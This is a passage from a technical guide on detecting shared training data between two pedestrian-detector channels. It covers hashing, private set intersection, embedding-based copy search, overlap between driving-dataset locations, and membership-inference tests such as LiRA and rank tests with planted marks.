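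Bloom filters can show that one of A's documents probably has a match in B, but not which document it matches, so an assessor can't inspect the pair. The assessor could use LSHBloom for a first pass and then check B's documents against an ordinary index of the A documents it flagged.

An index, like a list of file hashes, may outlive the documents it was built from. *PUFFER* (2026) describes an index for growing corpora that stores documents' band values in segments, each labelled with its source dataset. If channel B's supplier had kept such an index, an investigator could compute band values for channel A's documents and search the index for near-copies. This works only if the supplier also recorded its hash functions and normalisation rules.

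### Images and perceptual hashes

Images have no words to shingle, so the usual first tool for the pedestrian detectors is a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the image changes little. A common type, pHash, shrinks the image to a small greyscale square and uses a discrete cosine transform to break it into coarse and fine brightness patterns. It keeps 64 of the coarsest patterns and turns each into one bit, depending on whether its value is above or below the median. The number of bits in which two hashes differ is their Hamming distance, and a small distance suggests a copy. To speed up the search, the investigator can use a method related to banding and cut each 64-bit hash into four blocks of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most three bits, at least one block must be identical.

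*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that image hashes generally survive compression and resizing, but not filtering, rotation or cropping. They also produce false matches. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open collection of captioned images, used pHash to remove about 19.7 million duplicates within its sources and 1.94 million between them. But some unrelated pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bee, a bird and a motocross rider, had hashes that differed by only one bit. Driving footage may be more prone to false matches, because most frames have road at the bottom and sky at the top.

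To catch mirrored images, large crops and added watermarks, MONET's developers ran a second search using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an image so that similar images get similar lists. Hashing a mirrored copy of each image in A, as well as the original, would catch mirrored images with less computation.

Where two images match, the investigator still has to compare their labels.

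### Counting shared items without showing them

If competing suppliers refuse to show each other their data, private set intersection (PSI) lets them learn which items they have in common, or only how many, without revealing the rest. Exchanging lists of hashes is not safe, because anyone can hash a public dataset such as KITTI and see whether its images are on the other's list. PSI already has uses such as finding which of a person's contacts have joined a service and checking passwords against leaked ones, according to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026).

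In one classic version, each supplier picks a secret number, a for the first and b for the second. The first supplier converts each item x into a number h(x), raises it to the power a modulo a large prime, and sends the results. The second supplier raises these to the power b, shuffles them and sends them back, along with its own items converted the same way and raised to the power b. The first supplier then raises the second supplier's items to the power a. Any item that both hold appears in both lists as h(x)^(ab), since the order of the powers makes no difference. The first supplier can count these matches, but because of the shuffling it cannot tell which of its items matched.

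This counts only exact copies. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) suggests extending such protocols with hash functions that give similar items the same value. MinHash bands do roughly that, but the number of matching bands is hard to interpret. With 20 bands of 5 rows, an exact copy produces 20 matches, while a pair with a similarity of 0.8 produces about 6.6 on average, so 1,000 matches could mean 50 exact copies or about 150 pairs at 0.8 similarity. *xDup* (2026), which studies duplicate records across humanitarian organisations, tested private matching on MinHash values and found it less accurate than matching on the true Jaccard similarity. Newer "fuzzy" PSI protocols pair items that might be close, which can introduce false matches, and then filter the pairs.

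PSI also relies on each supplier to provide an accurate list. A supplier can lower the match count by leaving out an embarrassing dataset, and the secrecy makes the omission hard to notice. Nobody can inspect the matched pairs either. An assessor could at least ask the suppliers to run the protocol twice, first without and then with an agreed set of edited copies, and see how much the count rises.

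### A search with a known error rate

An investigator who can see both corpora can measure how well the search works. Before searching, the investigator copies 500 random items from A's corpus, alters the copies as a supplier might (recompressing, cropping or mirroring images, and shortening texts or replacing names), and mixes them into a working copy of B's corpus.

1. **Normalise.** Apply the same written rules to both corpora, and keep the originals.
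2. **Search.** Look for exact copies first, then for near-copies with a loose setting, and for text also for shared passages. Calculate the true similarity of every candidate pair.
3. **Check by hand.** Inspect a random sample of the matches other than the planted ones, including the weak ones. If 150 out of 200 are real copies, the precision is 75%, give or take 6 percentage points.
4. **Report recall on the planted copies.** If the search found 460 of the 500, recall is 92%, give or take 2.4 points. Give the figure for each kind of edit separately, because a good average can hide the fact that the search missed every mirrored image.

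Suppose the search also flags 8,000 items that the investigator did not plant, out of A's one million. The estimated number of shared items is then 8,000 × 0.75 / 0.92, or about 6,500, which is 0.65% of A's corpus. Dividing by the recall assumes that the supplier's edits resembled those in the planted items. If the supplier changed its copies in ways the investigator did not anticipate, the true number could be considerably higher.

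## Finding shared content with embeddings

Two items can have the same content but different bytes, words or layout. For example, a second car may film the same street a month later, one supplier may train a chatbot filter on the German translation of a document that the other used in English, or a labelling team may crop a photograph to little more than one pedestrian. To find such pairs, an investigator can compare the items' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to them.

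### How the search works

A neural network turns an image into numbers, layer by layer. A classifier converts the last layer's numbers into class names, while an embedding model outputs them directly, often as a list of several hundred. For text, the network produces one list per token and typically averages the lists. The individual numbers mean little to a person, but training makes the lists useful. Developers show the network pairs that should count as alike and adjust its weights until those pairs get closer lists than unrelated items do. An English sentence and its German translation will therefore get close lists only if the model learned from both languages, preferably from translated pairs.

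The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of the list u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and two identical lists have a cosine of 1. The investigator embeds both corpora with the same model, finds each A item's nearest neighbour in B (the item with the highest cosine), and keeps the pair if the cosine is above a threshold.

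### Copies, look-alikes and places

An embedding that suits one kind of search can be wrong for another. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) count two images as copies only if both come from the same original image. Their model, SSCD, learns to detect copies without human labels. The training program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it, blurring it or adding text. It rewards the network for giving those two versions similar embeddings and giving other photographs different ones. An extra term in the training objective pushes each embedding away from its nearest unrelated neighbour. This spreads the embeddings out evenly, so one similarity threshold can work for all kinds of image.

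The test of SSCD used 50,000 images, 10,000 of which were altered copies of images in a collection of one million. SSCD scored 61.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 13.1 for the general-purpose method it builds on. Strengthening the extra term improved copy detection but made the network worse at recognising what a photograph showed, because a copy detector has to keep different photographs of golden retrievers apart, while a classifier benefits from placing them close together.

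Semantic similarity search has the looser aim of finding items with similar content. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) used it to shrink training sets in *SemDeDup*. They embedded 440 million web images with CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures to captions, and sorted the embeddings into 50,000 clusters. Within each cluster, they kept one image from every group whose embeddings had cosine similarity above a threshold. Clustering reduced the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to about 5 trillion, but an independence search that used it would miss any two copies that land in different clusters.

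The method removed 20% of the images at a threshold of 0.999, 37% at 0.93, and 80% at 0.74. Abbas and colleagues distinguish altered versions of one picture from merely redundant pictures, such as two different retrievers in two different parks. As the threshold drops, the method removes more of the second kind. Removing 37% of the images did not reduce the accuracy of a model trained on the rest, which is a good reason for a developer to choose the 0.93 threshold but doesn't show that the removed images were copies.

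Other developers set the threshold for similar reasons. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) describes choosing the threshold by hand to reach a target dataset size. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports removing about 30% of its training videos with the same general approach. If a supplier's old notes mention "30% duplicates", an assessor should find out which threshold produced that figure before treating it as a count of copies.

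Place recognition, the third aim, needs a model that matches photographs of one location taken on different days. It should learn to rely on buildings and junctions and to ignore traffic and weather. A copy detector should reject such pairs of photographs, although Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD sometimes flags different photographs of the same landmark. Where GPS positions survive, the investigator can measure distances in metres, so place embeddings are for cases where someone has stripped the positions out.

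### Shared streets in driving data

nuScenes and Argoverse 2, like NAVSIM, include the same streets in their training and test data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that 79 to 86% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and 42 to 45% of those in Argoverse 2, lie within 5 metres of a training sample. It then redivides the data by area and retrains models that map lanes and road edges from sensor data. The best camera-only model's score falls from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on nuScenes, and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

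Another of their experiments makes memorisation the likely explanation. Training on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised that model's score by up to 24.9 points under the original division, where the test used the training streets, but by at most 0.7 under the new one, where it didn't.

Poh and colleagues, whose planning models scored lower on unfamiliar streets, also examined the maps that two of those models draw. With the original training set, one model drew road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road. In one scene, the official map lacked a drivable area that the cameras showed. Models trained on that street also left the area out, while models not trained there drew it. Two channels with no images in common could therefore acquire the same error if both learned from the same faulty map.

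There is some evidence for object detectors as well. When Poh and colleagues trained and tested a combined detection and planning model on nuScenes sets split by area, its detection score fell from 0.418 to 0.328. The two versions of the model were tested on different scenes, so the new scenes may simply have been harder.

How close two drives must be to count as the same place depends on the model. In the planning tests, the advantage of a familiar street was greatest within 2 metres of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres. But *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which builds maps from aerial and on-board images, reports a modest advantage for familiar areas when the model maps 60 by 30 metres, and a much larger one at 100 by 50. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a newer dataset that keeps 40 to 50 metres between its sets. A wide radius is safer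 for a long-range detector.

### The NEWS-COPY comparison

Comparing search methods fairly requires knowing every true copy in a collection, but nobody can read a large corpus to find them all. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues avoided this problem in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* by using old American newspapers. Local papers printed the same news agency stories at almost the same time, so annotators could find all the copies by reading the front pages from a single day.

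The researchers used software to locate the articles on scanned pages and convert them to text. They then grouped articles that shared at least 1% of their five-word sequences. Trained students split incorrect groups, merged groups that belonged together, and checked every ungrouped article. Two articles counted as duplicates if they came from the same original article, however much an editor had cut. Different reports of the same event and updated versions of an article did not count. Two people labelled the same 8,512 pairs and agreed on 98.1% of them. The dataset, NEWS-COPY, has 27,210 documents from 973 newspapers and 122,876 duplicate pairs. It includes four fully labelled days, two from 1930 and one each from 1955 and 1974, plus separate training data.

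Silcock and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose embedding model on the labelled pairs. In a slower variant, a second network also processed the most similar articles two at a time. They chose all thresholds on the 1955 day and tested on the other days. The scores below compare each method's grouping of the articles with the annotators', where 100 means identical and 0 is the score expected by chance.

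| Method | All test days | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash with LSH | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Full word overlap | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Trained embeddings | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Trained embeddings and second network | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The MinHash search used only ten hash functions, which makes its estimates rough. But calculating the overlap exactly barely helped, so the main problem was the text. Scanning errors and cuts had left duplicate pairs with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 on five-word shingles. At that similarity, a search using 20 bands of 5 rows would detect about one pair in a hundred. The gap between the methods is much smaller for the 1974 scans, which are cleaner.

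Without the extra training, the general-purpose embedding model scored 70.0, below MinHash. Its developers had trained it to recognise sentences with similar meanings, which is a different task. Even after retraining, 48 of 50 randomly chosen false matches were separate reports of the same event, such as two accounts of a fatal house fire in Colorado, and annotators had mislabelled the other two. Of 50 missed pairs, 16 involved a very bad scan, and in 15 one article lacked its opening paragraphs.

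The trained model also found copies in material unlike old newspapers. Among 90,671 patents from the web, it found 2,326 groups of duplicates, compared with 339 for a strict MinHash search. Some of the copies were machine translations into English with different wording. In a sample of 50 groups that only the embeddings had found, 4% were false, compared with 20% for recent news articles. The search is also practical for large collections. Ten million newspaper articles took under 12 hours on one graphics card, compared with less than four hours for MinHash.

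### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

Suppose the manufacturer has found a backup of channel B's images and searches it with a copy-detection model. For each of channel A's one million images, the investigator records the cosine with its nearest neighbour in B. The investigator then checks 200 random pairs in each band by eye, counting a pair as shared only if both images come from the same original frame. The invented results are:

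| Cosine with nearest neighbour | A's images in the band | Copies among 200 checked | Estimated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 6,000 | 196 | 5,880 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 4,000 | 170 | 3,400 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 15,000 | 20 | 1,500 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 75,000 | 2 | 750 |
| below 0.60 | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator who counts the images above the threshold would report an overlap of 1% at 0.80, 2.5% at 0.70 and 10% at 0.60. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 adds 90,000 images, of which only about 2,250 are copies. The rest only look similar, like two pictures of grey motorways with a lorry on the right.

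At a threshold of 0.80, about 93% of the flagged images are copies, but the search misses a fifth of the estimated 11,530 copies. At 0.70, it finds 93% of the copies, but fewer than half of the flagged images are copies. The lower threshold is better for making a shortlist. The corrected estimate of about 11,500 images, or 1.2% of A's corpus, is the figure to report because it depends much less on the threshold.

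Even that estimate is uncertain in the bottom row. With no copies found among 200 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. In a band of 900,000 images, that would be 13,500 copies, more than the search found altogether. Checking more random pairs would narrow this range slowly. Planting altered copies, as in the text and image searches above, shows more directly how often a real copy scores below 0.60.

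A similarity threshold also applies only to the model and kind of data it was chosen for. SSCD's developers recommend 0.75, which gave 90% precision on their test collection. *MONET* adopted the same threshold for web images after inspecting random pairs from narrow bands of similarity. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, with the notable exception of two unrelated bar charts drawn from the same template, which scored 0.92. Dashcam frames could produce similar false matches because the same bonnet and lane markings appear in every picture. For text, *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a fixed threshold such as 0.95 as typical, and warns of removing too much between 0.90 and 1.00. Investigators should therefore choose a threshold using labelled pairs from their own corpora, and check it on a separate set of labelled pairs.

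### Distances between whole datasets

Some tools skip the individual pairs and calculate one distance between two whole collections of embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are different items from A, b and b′ are different items from B, and k is a similarity score that falls as two embeddings move apart. If items are as similar on average between the collections as within each one, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable k, such as a bell-shaped curve, the true value is zero only if both collections follow the same distribution.

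Optimal transport measures how far one collection would have to move to become the other. For two collections of equal size, it pairs each item in A with a different item in B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average is the distance between the collections.

Neither the MMD nor the transport distance measures how many images two corpora share. If someone splits two million different images at random into two halves, the halves have no image in common, yet the MMD will be close to zero. The transport distance will stay above zero, because each image has to be paired with a different one, but it will be about as low as it gets for two separate samples from the same source. Two corpora of a million images each might also share 20,000 images from a public dataset, while the rest of A shows motorways and the rest of B shows city centres. Both distances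 would then be large. A small distance can still be a useful warning that the two corpora have similar coverage and similar gaps, such as a lack of people at dusk.

### Blind spots of the embedding model

An embedding search cannot match items on features that the model was trained to ignore. SSCD largely disregards text inside images, and it can miss a copied photograph that fills only a corner of a collage. The NEWS-COPY model reads at most the first 512 tokens of an article, so it would miss a shared passage that appears later. A perceptual hash can sometimes tell apart images that SSCD confuses, such as the two bar charts, whose hashes were 20 bits apart.

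Small details are a particular problem for the pedestrian detectors. The woman between the parked vans takes up so little of the picture that images of the street with and without her may have almost the same embedding. The investigator could cut out each labelled pedestrian and embed the cut-outs separately, but this would miss her because the annotator drew no box around her.

The most serious case is a channel built on the same model that the investigator uses for the search. Suppose channel B's supplier adapted its detector from CLIP, and the investigator searches with CLIP. If CLIP represents half-hidden people poorly, the search will be poor at finding shared images of them, and channel B may be poor at detecting them for the same reason. The search would then be weakest on the content most likely to make the channel fail. It is better to search with a model that neither channel was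 derived from, but without records the investigator may not know which models those are. Comparing the channels' internal representations to test for a common ancestor can help. The investigator can also repeat the search with a second embedding model that has a different design and training set, and check whether both searches miss the same planted copies.

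## Testing whether a single item was in a model's training set

If the manufacturer has no backup of channel B's data, it can still run B's detector on each of channel A's images and look for signs that the supplier trained the detector on that image. This method is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought it to machine learning as a threat to privacy, which is why researchers call these tests attacks. For example, someone who can tell that a hospital record was in a training set may learn that the patient was in hospital.

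### The loss threshold

The test compares two hypotheses about one image, x. The null hypothesis is that the supplier trained B without x, and the alternative is that x was included. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* by imagining a developer who has collected x with the rest of the data and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The investigator calculates a number from the model's response to x and rejects the null hypothesis if that number would be very unusual for a model trained without x. The false positive rate is the probability, over the random choices made in training, that a model trained without x produces such a number.

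The simplest measure is the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss on an image is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If p is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and if p is 0.6, it is about 0.51. Training lowers the loss on the training images more than on other images, so the investigator could flag every image whose loss is below, say, 0.05. A detector's loss also counts errors in the position of the boxes, so the investigator needs the labels used in training as well as the image. If B's supplier drew its own boxes, calculating the loss from A's labels would give the wrong value.

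A single loss threshold cannot separate images a detector was trained on from images that are easy. Any detector has a low loss on an empty motorway. The photograph of the woman between the parked vans is a worse case, because A's annotator drew no box around her. If a detector misses her, its output matches the faulty label and its loss is low, whether or not its supplier had the photograph.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested a single threshold on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold detected 0.1% of the training images, the same as guessing.

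### Reference models and the likelihood ratio

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for how easy each image is. It compares B's response to x with the responses of reference models, which the investigator trains with or without x.

1. Collect a pool of images like those that B's supplier probably used, including x. Train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. With 256 models, about 128 will have trained on x.
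2. Run every reference model on x, record its confidence p in the correct answer, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). After this conversion, the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the models trained with x, and another to the values from the models trained without it.
4. Run channel B on x and divide the heights of the two curves at B's value:

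   Λ(x) = p_in(φ) / p_out(φ)

5. Flag x if Λ(x) is above a threshold, which the investigator sets so that the test rarely flags an image that a reference model did not train on.

Suppose the reference models trained with a certain image have an average φ of 4, those trained without it have an average of 2, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. Channel B's confidence is 0.97, so its φ is about 3.5. The ratio is e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−1.5²/2), or about 2.7, so B's response is 2.7 times as likely if the supplier trained on the image as if it didn't. For an easier image, the two averages might be 3.6 and 3.4. The same confidence would give a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

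An "offline" version uses only models trained without x and checks whether B's confidence is unusually high for such a model. This takes less compute because it doesn't require training new models for every new image, but it has less statistical power. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, Jebreel and colleagues detected 10.3% of the training images with the full version and 3.3% with the offline one.

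### Results for language models

Few researchers can afford to train a hundred large language models to test one, so for years nobody knew how well LiRA would work on them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from the C4 dataset. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million documents and used 128 reference models for each test.

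The main reported metric is AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training item higher than a randomly chosen item from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

For models that saw each document once, and were trained on an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 (489 million parameters) to 0.699 (85 million parameters). The largest model scored 0.553. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

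Repeating the training data made much more difference. When a 140-million-parameter model was trained ten times on about 7 million documents, the AUC rose to 0.797. With a smaller set of about 524,000 documents, it was 0.864 after two passes and close to 1 after thirteen. A safety filter fine-tuned for many passes on a small set of examples may therefore be much easier to test than the large model underneath it.

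Decisions about single documents were unstable even where the test did better than chance on average. For each document, Hayes and colleagues applied LiRA to 64 models that had been trained on it. On average, LiRA correctly identified the document as a training item in 54% of the models, and for many documents the figure was close to half. The result for a document could therefore depend on the random seed, which sets the order of the training data.

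The most confident decisions were more accurate. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores, 713 were training items. But half of the candidates in that experiment were training items. If only 2% had been, as in the case where B's supplier used 20,000 of A's million images, about 5% of the documents above the same threshold would have been training items.

Some tests use less compute by omitting reference models and relying on signals such as the loss, the least likely words in a text, or how perturbing the model's weights changes the loss. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six of these tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data and copies of the models saved partway through training. It compared text that came just before a saved copy with text that came after it. Because the developers had shuffled the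 data, both sets are samples from the same source and differ only in whether the saved copy had been trained on them. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the six tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

Duan, Suri and colleagues had already found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that tests "barely outperform random guessing" in most settings. They attributed this partly to models being trained on huge amounts of text for only a few passes. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to run LiRA, so their result does not contradict that of Hayes and colleagues. But for text that a large model processed once in pretraining, an assessor should give almost no weight to a test without reference models.

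### Results for image models

Developers usually train image models on the same images dozens of times, which should make the test easier. But they also take steps against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training images instead of learning general patterns, and these steps remove much of what the test relies on. Jebreel and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 reference models on classifiers trained in different ways. They started with the usual research set-up, then added measures such as rotating images, changing colours and pasting pieces of images together. Finally, they combined these measures with a network already trained on a large general image collection.

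The table applies their power at a false positive rate of 0.1% to the invented case in which B's supplier used 20,000 of A's million images. In every row, the test also flags 980 images the supplier did not use.

| Classifier under test | Power | Used images flagged | Share of flagged images that the supplier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual set-up | 10.3% | 2,054 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 545 | 36% |
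| CIFAR-10, measures and pretrained network | 0.5% | 104 | 10% |
| German traffic signs, usual set-up | 0.27% | 55 | 5% |
| German traffic signs, measures and pretrained network | 0.11% | 22 | 2% |

In the bottom row, the flagged images are hardly more likely to come from B's training set than images picked at random. A commercial pedestrian detector probably resembles the lower rows more than the top one, because its supplier had good reason to make it work on unfamiliar streets, and many detectors start from a pretrained network.

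Both kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier in the first two rows got about 94% of new images right, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between them. The first kind's average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on its training images, while the second kind's was 1.9 times as high.

Three of the same researchers, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), propose in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that at least 95% of the items a test flags should actually be in the training set before anyone relies on the result. In the invented case, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test would need a power of 93% to meet that standard. They also consider any test that needs two or more extra models too expensive for a typical attacker. A manufacturer defending a safety claim may well be willing to train a hundred detectors,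 so cost is a weaker objection here than the error rates.

Image classifiers show the same instability as language models. In their LiRA experiments, Jebreel and colleagues repeated the procedure twelve times with different random seeds and a very strict threshold. The twelve runs together flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 were flagged in every run. The ranking of images by likelihood ratio changed much less between runs. An investigator can therefore use LiRA's ranking to decide which images to look into first. The investigator could then check, for instance, whether those images came from a public dataset that B's supplier could have downloaded.

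Access to a network's inner layers can improve these tests considerably. Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) report in *LeakBoost* that probing those layers before applying an existing test raised the AUC on image classifiers from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. In *Membership Inference Test* (2026), Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues trained a small network to recognise training images from the activations they cause inside a classifier, with a precision of 70 to 80%. Their method needs images known to be in the training set, and the manufacturer has none for channel B unless part of B's corpus turns up. They also measured that precision on sets in which half the images were training images, and it would be far lower here.

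Object detectors have been studied less than classifiers. Park and Kang (2020) published what they describe as the first such test for detectors in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*. They drew a detector's predicted boxes on a blank canvas and trained a second network to judge from the drawing whether the image had been in the training set. The test worked on both of the main detector designs of the time. The method suits a sealed unit that returns only boxes, but the experiments predate the stricter evaluations that made the results for classifiers look much weaker.

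### The false positive rate of a test on channel B

All these error rates come from experiments in which the researchers trained the models themselves and knew the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish the false positive rate for a model whose training is unknown. The rate is a probability over models trained without x, but the investigator has only one finished model, which may have been trained with x. Estimating the rate requires training new models in the same way on the same data without x. The data and method are usually secret for a commercial model, and the computing would cost too much for a large one. Hayes and colleagues agree that setting the false positive rate in practice is an unresolved problem.

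Cost is less of an obstacle for a pedestrian detector, which a well-equipped team can retrain many times. But the records of B's training data are missing, so the investigator has to build reference models from some other pool of images. Nobody can say how much their behaviour differs from that of a detector trained on B's real corpus with x removed.

A LiRA threshold may produce more false positives than intended even when the reference models are trained by exactly the same method as the model under test. Jebreel and colleagues set their threshold using such reference models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers with measures against overfitting, the rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between classifiers.

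Researchers have tried to get around the problem by running the test on items the developer cannot have used and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues use an example to show why this doesn't measure the false positive rate for the item in question, x. Suppose that models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 otherwise, and always have a loss of 1 on other items they weren't trained on. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag x half the time. But it will never flag the other items, so its false positive rate will appear to be zero.

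The rank test described below avoids this difficulty if x is drawn at random from the same set as the comparison items. Zhang and colleagues find that the comparison items researchers have chosen do not meet that condition.

The usual comparison set is material created after the developer finished training. A well-known benchmark for language models treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and compares them with articles from 2023 onwards. But the newer articles mention newer events. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that identifies 94.7% of the older articles, at a false positive rate of 5%, by counting words alone, without using the language model. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova report similar shifts in datasets used to test models that handle images as well as text. If the manufacturer compared A's images with new footage, B might respond differently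 only because the new footage shows e-scooters or because the cameras have improved.

Investigators can "debias" the data by choosing comparison items that look as much like the suspected ones as possible. One group compared scientific papers from the month before a language model's cutoff date with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart, but the method doesn't test older papers. The developer may also have downloaded its papers a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspected ones were in the training data, even if many earlier ones were. Cutoff dates can be too early as well, since OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data is newer than the official date.

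Cleaning up the comparison set can introduce a new bias. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark whose makers removed held-out texts that overlapped with the training data. The removal made the two sets different, and on some parts of the benchmark, a classifier that only counted words distinguished them with an AUC of up to 0.86.

**Unpublished drafts.** An author could compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. A much higher probability for the published version would suggest that the model trained on it, but final versions also tend to be better written than drafts, and other documents discuss the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model whose developer removed every passage of the books from its training data would still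 assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about him.

This last objection matters more to a judge than to a safety assessor. A developer who never copied the book has a good defence in court. But if channel B learned channel A's labelling errors from a third party's dataset that reused A's labels, the two channels still share a cause of failure.

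### Images that resemble training images

Some candidates are more likely than others to be false positives. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) took the images that a test had most confidently identified as training images. For each one, they searched a large public collection for similar images of the same class that the model had never seen, and ran the test on those.

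For LiRA on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the false positive rate rose to about 1.1% from 0.034% on one and 0.011% on the other, which are 32-fold and 103-fold increases. On a classifier for house numbers, the rate tripled from 1.3%. These classifiers were badly overfitted, with accuracies of 97 to 98% on the CIFAR-10 training images and 58 to 75% on new ones, so the exact ratios may not apply to a good detector. But the explanation is more general. A network responds similarly to images it represents similarly, so a test based on those responses has trouble telling them apart.

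Rezaei and Liu compare this with firearms examiners, who match bullets to guns. In studies where the right gun was always among the choices, examiners made false matches in 0.02% of cases. In a study without that guarantee, the rate was 1.5%. Validating a membership test on a set that includes all the real training images has the same flaw as the studies with the guarantee.

Driving footage is full of near-identical frames. If B's supplier filmed a junction that also appears in A's corpus, the test may flag A's frame although the supplier never had it. Counting that frame as a shared file would be an error, but the flag may still correctly suggest that both channels learned from the same junction. Rezaei and Liu suggest that these tests are better at identifying groups of similar images than individual ones, so an investigator should report each flagged image as "this image or something very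 like it". To see how serious the problem is, the investigator can also run the test on similar images that B's supplier cannot have had, such as unreleased frames from the same drives.

### Random marks and the rank test

There is one kind of membership test whose false positive rate needs no retraining to establish. Before releasing any data, its owner draws a mark at random from a set X of possible marks and adds it to the data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, the owner calculates the model's loss on every mark in X, or on a large random sample of them, and sorts the results from lowest to highest. If the real mark is among the first k, the owner concludes that the developer trained on the data. Then

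false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible marks. The proof takes only a few lines. If the developer did not train on the mark, the model is the same whichever mark the owner drew. For that model, at most k of the marks can occupy the first k places. The owner drew one mark from |X|, each with the same probability, so the chance of having drawn one of those k is at most k/|X|. The argument holds for any model, including an oddly behaved one, so nobody has to know how the developer trained it.

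The manufacturer could prepare 1,000 faint random patterns, draw one by lot and add it to the images it shares with suppliers. It could later measure a supplier's detector's average loss on images carrying each pattern, and conclude that the detector was trained on the shared images if the drawn pattern had one of the ten lowest losses. This test would have a false positive rate of at most 1%. The draw must be random, and the manufacturer must be able to prove it, for example by depositing the list of patterns and the result with a notary. The pattern must also be meaningless, so that it does not influence anything else a developer might collect. In a safety application, it should also be unrelated to the labels, or a detector might learn to treat it as a sign that a pedestrian is present.

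The formula limits false positives but does not guarantee any power. A supplier's cropping or compression may destroy a faint pattern, and a detector may learn nothing from a pattern that appears in a few images out of a million. For text, the owner can use a watermark, which shifts the choice of words slightly towards a secret random list. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a watermark in a model when only 5% of its training text carried it. (They also accept long passages that a model reproduces word for word as evidence, but a pedestrian detector produces no text or images.)

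It is too late to use planted marks to test channel B, because the manufacturer would have had to plant them before the supplier collected its data. Adding a mark to A's images now cannot show what B learned years ago.

### What control of channel A's pipeline adds

Unlike an outsider, the manufacturer can train copies of A's detector on random halves of A's corpus, treat each copy in turn as the unknown model, and measure the test's false positive rate and power against the true answers. The results strictly apply only to detectors trained like A's, but they can help the manufacturer decide whether to test B. If LiRA detects 0.5% of the training images under these favourable conditions, there is little point in running it on B.

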